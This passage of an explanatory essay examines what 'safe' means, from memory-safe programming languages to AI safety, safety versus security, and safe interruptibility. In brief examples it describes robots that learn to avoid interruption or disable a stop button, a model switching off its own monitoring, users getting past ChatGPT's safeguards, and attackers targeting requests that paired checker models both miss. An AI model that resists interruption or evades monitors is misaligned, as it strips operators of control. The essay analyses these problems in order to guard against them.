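Counts of vulnerabilities can also mislead in the other direction, because an entry for a Rust library and one for a C program may record different things. *What constitutes a vulnerability?*, a blog post by a Rust developer, discusses a bug in a standard Rust function that repeats a piece of text. If the length times the number of repetitions was too large for the computer's integers, the function reserved too little memory and wrote beyond it. Rust's developers published this as a vulnerability, although it put at risk only programs that used the function with such large values. By that rule, the post argues, C would have a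 practically infinite number of vulnerabilities, since its basic operations allow the same mistake everywhere.

### Who should use the word?

Ladkin sees little chance that anyone will confuse "type-safe" or "memory-safe" with safety from harm. But a qualified name can still mislead people about what it covers. In his message, Ladkin, an experienced safety engineer, presumed that memory safety includes freedom from memory leaks, in which a program holds on to memory it no longer needs. Carbon's list doesn't include leaks, and Rust allows them. A manager choosing a language could make the same mistake.

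Ladkin objects to plain "safe" because safety depends partly on a program's surroundings. The same program might control a toy or a ventilator. When computer scientists call a program safe because it meets its specification, he would call it reliable. He often tells them so, and some respond with "a metaphorical shrug".

He also suggests how the habit began. People attributed about 80 per cent of the software flaws in early public records to programs writing past the end of a piece of memory. Strongly typed languages prevented this, so programmers called them safe, meaning free from that unwanted behaviour. To a safety engineer, the unwanted behaviour is whatever could cause harm.

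On their page, Carbon's developers use "safety" without a qualifier to mean the safety of a whole system, including the people who use it. They use "code safety" to mean limits on what a program can do when it has bugs, and they call it "often necessary but not sufficient" for the safety of the system. "Often" is accurate, because a pump with a mechanical limit on its flow may be safe enough even if its program is in C. This convention would prevent most of the confusion that Ladkin complains about, though the same page uses "hazard" for a risky piece of code, while safety engineers use it for a source of harm.

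In *Memory Safety is a Red Herring*, Klabnik, who has programmed in Rust since 2012, recalls telling someone that Python is memory-safe and that any trouble comes from the C code it calls. This was the standard answer, but it began to bother him because it seemed to rely on everybody knowing what he meant. He also argues that a strict reading would make the term useless. Every useful program has to call the operating system, which does not offer memory-safe access, so no program would count as memory-safe.

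He concludes there that the important distinction is between languages whose behaviour is defined by default and languages in which undefined behaviour can occur anywhere. Jung makes nearly the same distinction and would not call a language "memory-safe" unless it systematically prevents undefined behaviour. Klabnik doubts, however, that "undefined behavior is scary" would have attracted as many people to Rust. He later defended the term by comparing it to a proof, which always starts from assumptions. The comparison is persuasive as long as people state the assumptions and the assumptions usually hold.

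The term "memory-safe" now has consequences outside programming. Klabnik cites a report in which security agencies from five governments urge companies to adopt memory-safe languages and list C#, Go, Java, Python, Rust and Swift. Go is on the list, although Jung found that one of its designers, Rob Pike, had called it "not purely memory safe" in 2012. Watson and colleagues complain that buyers and regulators have no shared terms for what they want. They propose a standard with levels of assurance that would separate deterministic from probabilistic protection. A buyer could then ask for a level, as engineers do with safety integrity levels, without settling what "memory-safe" means.

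"Memory-safe" states a guarantee without exceptions, but the guarantee covers only memory errors and depends on the trusted base being correct. Comparing it to a safety belt is therefore a poor defence of the name. When a belted driver dies, people don't conclude that the standard for belts is wrong. But when checked Rust code corrupts memory because of a bug in the standard library, Rust's developers treat the bug as a breach of their guarantee and fix it. Such a bug is a real objection to calling a language "memory-safe", and replying that belts fail too doesn't answer it. The Cloudflare outage was a different problem, which memory safety was never meant to prevent.

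## What should "safe" promise when it is said of an AI system?

Programmers who call a language memory-safe can point to a list of errors it must prevent, but there is no agreed list for calling an AI system safe. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, found no single concise definition of safety. Workshop participants called a drone safe if it does not hit the ceiling, a vision system safe if it withstands attackers, and a chatbot safe if it does not make things up. They agreed that the harm depends on the setting. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs help to get around.

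### How much danger can a safe AI carry?

Some computer scientists count a system as safe only if it never makes a false claim. They have proved that if a system is safe in this sense and people assume that it is, there are problems that a person can easily solve and the system can't. Roughly, this is because someone can ask the system whether this statement is true: "You will never answer yes to this question." If it answers yes, it has made a false claim, so a safe system never answers yes. The statement is therefore true, and anyone who assumes the system is safe can work this out, but the system can't confirm it.

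At the other extreme, some researchers who worry about human extinction set a very low bar for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most tasks. They call an AGI safe if deploying it carries at most a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Nobody would call a medicine safe at that limit, where the expected number of deaths is at least 500 million.

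These researchers choose this bar because they expect an AGI to kill everyone by default, and so think nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the risk down to 50 per cent. They think going further should be easier, much as one can improve on a program that gives the right answer 51 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, the majority answer from 10,001 runs will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Nobody can deploy a potentially lethal AGI 10,001 times, so the comparison works only if people who understood enough to reach 50 per cent would also understand how to improve the design, which is plausible but unproven. The researchers also require the AGI to be powerful enough to be useful, since a machine that does nothing would otherwise pass.

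Most other uses lie between these two and resemble the ISO/IEC definition, under which a technology is safe if a society accepts its risks. One proposal divides technologies into four levels: too dangerous for anyone to use, safe only in careful hands, safe unless someone is reckless or malicious, and so safe that nobody could do serious harm. Flying an airliner is on the second level and driving a car is on the third. These levels explain some quarrels about AI. Two people may both be right when one calls a system safe because trained staff can run it without accidents and the other calls it dangerous because a malicious user could do great damage with it.

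Numbered levels can confuse people too. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes as a type of safety integrity level. But a higher safety integrity level means that a protective device fails less often, whereas a higher AI Safety Level, as the paper describes it, means that the AI system could do more harm. Someone who knows safety integrity levels from boilers might therefore think an AI system at level 3 is safer than one at level 2.

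### Does a safe thing need a standard?

Some researchers argue that we can't call a system safe until we can say what would make it unsafe. Engineers can rate a metal rod for a given load, time and range of temperatures, and then test whether it bends too far. Nobody has a similar specification for a language model, so on this view people who call one safe often mean only that they haven't yet been convinced it will hurt anyone.

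One reply also uses a rod. If two cars contain identical rods, but a safety standard for such rods exists in only one case, the cars are equally safe because the standard doesn't change the steel. The person who gave this example added that fitting the rod without a standard would still be foolish. Others pointed out that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe to be near, even though there is no standard for grizzly bears.

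The reply is correct about the rod, but a narrower version of the original complaint still holds. A rod may be strong enough even if nobody has tested it, just as Hansson's untested ship may never sink. But a mechanic who *tells* a customer that the rod is safe needs to know what load it has to carry. The researcher who started the argument accepted roughly this version, agreeing that nobody can reasonably claim a system is safe in some respect without an idea of what failing in that respect would be.

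That idea need not be a formal specification. Testers who try and fail to make a model do something plainly harmful have learned something, even if nobody has listed every harm in advance. But their result supports only a claim about the harms they tried to produce.

### What belongs to "AI safety"?

In "AI safety", as in "safety check", the noun "safety" gives the purpose of the work, so the field can exist whether or not any AI system is safe. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count a research project as part of the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

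They defend this definition against two narrower ones. The "catastrophic conception" limits the field to disasters that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that it arbitrarily excludes much of the work of safety researchers, most of whom run experiments on existing models. They also object that it separates problems with a common origin. For example, a language model may produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

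The "engineering conception" treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and includes only work that uses that field's methods. This would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license developers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a company could then claim to care about safety while ignoring research that engineers don't do. Their own broad definition still includes engineering whenever it aims to reduce harm.

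Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field need not neglect catastrophes, because research on them would still get priority, but only if it promised to reduce harm the most. This is reasonable in principle, but funders would have to compare a measurable harm today with a disputed chance of disaster later, and the definition doesn't help them do that.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the meaning of "safety" has widened, without taking a side on whether it should. They start from safety science, which, like ISO/IEC, counts harm to health, property and the environment. They find that in discussions of AI, the word has come to cover new kinds of harm, such as discrimination and human extinction, and milder harms, such as anxiety from using social media.

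A comparison with an older paper shows the downward spread. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) counted an unwanted event as a harm only if its severity passed some threshold, and gave choosing the top story on a news website as a task where mistakes were not safety hazards. Nine years later, Fearnley and Habli cite personalised feeds as a danger to users' mental health. Extinction fits their account of sideways spread less well, because killing everyone harms human health in the ordinary sense. The risk is new mainly in its scale and speculative nature, although some writers also include a loss of human control over the future.

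A wider meaning of "safe" has drawbacks. Fearnley and Habli quote a journalist who asks readers to imagine that OSHA, besides preventing injuries at work, also had to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. But they see a benefit for safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to try to show that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Because "safety" may cover so many things, the author of a safety case has to specify which harms it covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

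### Is it safety, obedience or security?

A car company might want its automated car to get into the correct lane before a turn. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, calls this a system requirement because it describes what the car is for. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reaches the correct lane by forcing others to brake too hard meets the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement.

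Khlaaf argues that AI developers confuse the two when they equate safety with alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. In her view, alignment is a kind of system requirement, and safety engineers have to look for harm that results from meeting requirements as well as from failing to meet them. The English chemical reactor, for example, overheated while its computer followed instructions.

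An alignment researcher could fairly object that a car that cuts in is not aligned, because human values include not hurting other drivers. But the developers would still have to discover that the manoeuvre is dangerous, so Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment, however good the developers' intentions are.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, makes a related complaint about leading AI companies' frameworks for what their models must not be able to do without extra safeguards. Singhal thinks these frameworks provide security rather than safety, for three reasons. First, companies measure a model against their own policies rather than the risk that society tolerates. Second, they guard a boundary around the model, while safety depends on everything around it, including its users. Third, a safety engineer can stop when the remaining risk is tolerable, but someone defending against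 an attacker who keeps adapting has no such stopping point.

The paper illustrates the difference between security and safety with a gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open. The gun is secure, because nobody else can use it. Whether people are safe from it depends on the owner, and on the laws and habits that govern owners.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as concerning unintended harm and security as concerning deliberate attacks. If a model disables its own monitoring with no human attacker involved, preventing this is a matter of safety under their definition. Singhal would class it as security because the model has broken its developer's policy.

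Part of this disagreement is about words, but the complaint about who sets the limits is more substantial. Under its framework, for example, Meta commits to go ahead only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, but Meta decides what is acceptable. Singhal accepts that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can make people safer, but doing so doesn't show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

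### Can a model be safe by itself?

In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Jeffrey Snover argues that the question "Is this model safe?" makes no sense. He compares a model to a hard disk. A hospital that keeps its only copy of patients' records on a disk has an unsafe system. If it copies the records to disks in three distant places and checks them regularly, it can have a safe system built from the same kind of disk. An AI model is also a component, so in his view only the system around it can be safe or unsafe.

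Snover then imagines an application that can give only two answers about a photograph, "hot dog" and "not hot dog". Its mistakes would hardly hurt anyone, however capable the model inside is. The same model would be dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check them.

The argument is right about how engineers make things safe, but too strict about the word "safe". People call a ladder safe even though its safety also depends on the person, the wall and the floor, and they mean that it is safe in normal use. "Safe model" can mean something similar. But a general-purpose model has vastly more normal uses than a ladder, so the claim covers more and needs far more evidence.

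Khlaaf thinks such models have so many possible uses that their risk is intractable to evaluate. She recommends borrowing from automated driving the idea of an operational design domain, which describes the conditions a system is designed for. A shuttle bus's domain might be dry roads, daylight and speeds below 30 kilometres an hour. A developer could similarly call a model safe for summarising hospital letters that a nurse will check, and make no claim about its other uses.

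### How far is an AI safeguard like a safety belt?

A driver can look up how much a seat belt lowers her risk of death. Snover complains that AI models come with no such figures. A disk's data sheet lists its error rates, while architects who build with AI get "categories of concern".

Developers can estimate some failure rates by testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an automated car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about three million miles without a failure. By the same reasoning, showing that a system meets the aircraft regulators' limit of one failure in a billion hours would take about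 three billion hours without a failure.

Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by measuring parts and combining the results. That is difficult with software because, as Khlaaf points out, it doesn't wear out at random as hardware does. It fails systematically, whenever the conditions for a fault occur. A program that mishandles 29 February fails on one day in 1,461, but that rate depends on the dates it handles. If it moves to a task that involves more leap days, it will fail more often even if its code stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an automated car's record could become outdated in the same way if human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

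Belts and AI systems also differ in how easily people notice a failure. If a belt's buckle jams, the car's owner notices and takes the car to a garage, but an AI system may give no sign that it has failed. Varshney describes one remedy, the reject option, in which a model gives no answer when its confidence is low and a person handles the case instead. For example, a model that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious will usually have low confidence about a mole that looks a little like both, and a doctor can then examine it. But a photograph of a rare disease, unlike anything in the training data, may fall far from the model's dividing line between the two categories, and the model's confidence will then be high without good reason. Varshney therefore recommends that a person always examine unusual cases.

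Monitoring has a similar weakness. *Science of Safe AI* notes that a program which checks a system while it runs usually doesn't know the correct answer either. Snover adds that engineers have had decades to learn how ordinary components should fall back to a simpler way of working, but are still finding out what this means for AI. Researchers learned how well safety belts work from many thousands of deaths, but recovery from the worst harms is impossible, and nobody could learn from a disaster that left no survivors.

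On the third point, the comparison with belts fails because AI systems, unlike belts, have attackers. Lin and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, which the receiver recalculates. If noise has changed a digit, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But someone who changes the message on purpose can replace the checksum too. To prevent this, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A safeguard that catches nearly all accidental errors may therefore fail to stop any deliberate ones.

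The steel safe is a better precedent, but passing even a tough test is little evidence that a product will withstand attackers with more time or better ideas. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI had experts evaluate ChatGPT over several months, but users got round its precautions within a day of release. Every burglar has to drill for himself, whereas someone who finds a way past a chatbot's safeguards can share it with thousands of people for free. On the other hand, a company that runs a model on its own computers can repair it for all users at once, which no safe maker can do.

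Finally, safeguards differ in whether they fail together. If one driver's safety belt tears, the belts in other cars should still work, unless they came from the same faulty batch. Copies of an AI model, however, are all alike. Singhal observes that a model concentrates the judgement of many people in a single set of numbers, so a systematic flaw reaches every place where people use the model, unless something else catches it.

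If 1,000 hospitals each have their own doctor, and each doctor has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a certain rare case, about ten hospitals will get it wrong when the case comes up everywhere. If all the hospitals instead use one model, with a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes it misjudge the case, the average is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no hospital gets it wrong and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. Having all the hospitals fail together is worse if those that got the case right could have taken the others' patients or noticed their mistakes.

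The same problem arises when a second model checks the first. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several models to detect malicious requests, provided that the models fail independently. Suppose each of two models misses one such request in 100. If they learned from much the same text and half of their failures are shared, the beta-factor model for boiler valves implies that both miss about one in 200, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if they failed independently. An attacker would also concentrate on the requests that both models miss. Anyone who presents the second model as an extra layer of defence should therefore measure how often the two fail on the same requests, including those that skilled attackers have chosen.

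### "Safely interruptible"

Some names for technical properties of AI have exact definitions, so one can ask what each property is safe against, for whom, to what degree and on what assumptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong consider robots that learn by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning). Their example is a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside.

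In a simplified example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside, but nothing if someone interrupts it. If people interrupt half of its trips outside, fetching earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted that. A robot that lost rewards whenever someone pressed its stop button might likewise learn to disable the button. A safely interruptible robot doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

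Whether a robot has this property depends on how it learns. After each action, it revises its estimate of what that action is worth. Two common methods move the estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × (the value of the *best* next action)
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × (the value of the next action that the robot *actually takes*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that *r* is 0, *γ* is 0.9, the best next action is worth 1, and a person forces the robot to stop, which is worth 0. The target is 0.9 in Q-learning and 0 in Sarsa, so Sarsa learns that going outside is bad, while Q-learning ignores the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by having it use an action the robot would have chosen if nobody had intervened.

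The property is meant to help the operator, and indirectly anyone the robot might hurt. But it holds only in the long run, so an interrupted robot may still behave in a biased way as long as the bias shrinks towards zero. The definition also doesn't require the stop button to work every time. A robot that people always stop in certain situations can't learn enough about those situations, so Orseau and Armstrong let it ignore the button with a probability that falls over time. In one of their theorems, about an idealised learner that can deal with any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, the button works at step *t* with probability 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). With natural logarithms, the button still fails about one time in 14 after a million steps. They leave open whether the probability that it works could rise faster. A robot that has already learned the best behaviour can obey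 every time.

The assumptions are also strong. The designers must have given the robot the correct reward. For Q-learning, the proof also requires that the robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and that it can get from any situation to any other. This last requirement rules out a robot that can break itself beyond repair, which is one of the cases where an operator would most want a stop button. The theorem about the idealised learner does not have this requirement, but no computer could carry out that learner's calculations.

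*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that the definition doesn't naturally extend to several robots, because they may learn from one another's interruptions. A robot that no one has ever stopped could learn to stay indoors by watching others.

In "safely interruptible", "safely" describes the interruption, not the robot, so a safely interruptible robot with a chainsaw may still be extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, omits the adverb and describes the aim as an agent that does not learn to avoid future interruptions. He treats this as part of the larger problem of building an advanced agent that lets people correct their mistakes in making it. "Interruptible without learning to resist" would be a clumsier name, but an operator would learn more from it.

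### "Safe exploration"

A robot that learns by trial and error may try something harmful. Orseau and Armstrong mention, as a separate problem, keeping the robot from damaging its surroundings or itself while it learns. Lin and colleagues list "safe exploration" among the concerns of AI safety. A reader can tell from the name that the protection applies during learning, but not which harms it covers or how reliably it prevents them. The name could describe a robot that has fewer accidents than before or one that can't have a certain accident at all.

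The stronger claim requires knowledge that is available before the robot starts learning. *Science of Safe AI* describes how control engineers define a set of safe conditions and design a system so that it never leaves them under normal circumstances. Suppose a drone is learning to fly indoors at up to 4 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. At top speed, it needs 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 metres to stop. If a separate program takes over and brakes whenever the drone comes within 2 metres of a wall ahead, the drone can try any manoeuvre elsewhere and will never hit a wall. But if a draught from an open door halves its braking power, it needs 4 metres to stop from top speed and hits the wall.

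The guarantee protects the drone and the wall, and only while the drone can brake as hard as its designers assumed. It does not protect a person who walks up to the drone from the side. It also conflicts with safe interruptibility, because the proof that Q-learning has this property requires the robot to try every action in every situation, and a safe drone must never try some of them. An engineer who wanted both properties would have to limit the proof to the permitted actions.

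### "Guaranteed safe AI"

The name "guaranteed safe AI" contains both words that critics of safety labels worry about. Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to AI systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, to show that the system meets the specification *according to the world model*.

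For example, suppose a hospital pump gives a drug every four hours. In the world model, each millilitre raises the level of the drug in the blood by one unit, and the body removes half of it between doses. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10, and the pump's program never gives more than 5 millilitres at a time. The level starts at zero. If it is at most 10 after one dose, it falls to at most 5 before the next dose and then rises to at most 10 again. It therefore never exceeds 10, however long the treatment lasts.

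A patient with weak kidneys may need eight hours to remove half of the drug. After three doses of 5 millilitres, her level is about 11 and rising towards 17. The world model was wrong about this patient, even though the proof contains no mistake and the program behaved as verified.

Dalrymple and colleagues foresee this problem and ask for world models that err on the side of caution. The pump's designers could assume that any patient may need up to eight hours. The largest dose that keeps the level below 10 would then be about 2.9 millilitres. That dose would protect the patient with weak kidneys, but the level in other patients would never rise above 6, which may be too low to help them.

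Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that such proofs only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather developers worked directly on the dangers that concern them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the original proposal, treats this talk and an essay by Andrew Dickson as the two most substantial critiques.

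Dickson's essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules from which to build a world model. One commenter replied that physicists do know the fundamental laws that govern everyday matter. This doesn't help much with the pump, because nobody can calculate from those laws how fast a particular patient's kidneys work. The commenter's better reply is that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, since they can design ones that are easy to verify. A pump with a small reservoir, for instance, can't give a large overdose whatever its program does.

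Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem moves, but moving it can be useful. A doctor who reads the pump's world model can see the assumption about kidneys and object to it. If the makers had only tested the pump on 1,000 healthy volunteers, they would have relied on the same assumption without writing it down. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every test relies on a similar assumption, that the test cases are enough like those in real use. The benefit shrinks as the system's task grows. People can check a page of equations about one drug, but a world model for an AI system that gives advice to millions of people would have to cover much of human life.

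The name suggests more than the definition requires. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" to mean the most important requirements on a system's behaviour, which is broader than its meaning in formal proofs about programs. Their guarantee may be only an upper limit on the probability of harm, so a system with a proven risk of one death in a million uses could qualify. They want society to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation, which would answer Singhal's complaint about companies that set their own limits. A label that gave this level and the main assumption, such as "at most one overdose in a million treatments, for patients with normal kidneys", would show a nurse at once which patients the guarantee doesn't cover.
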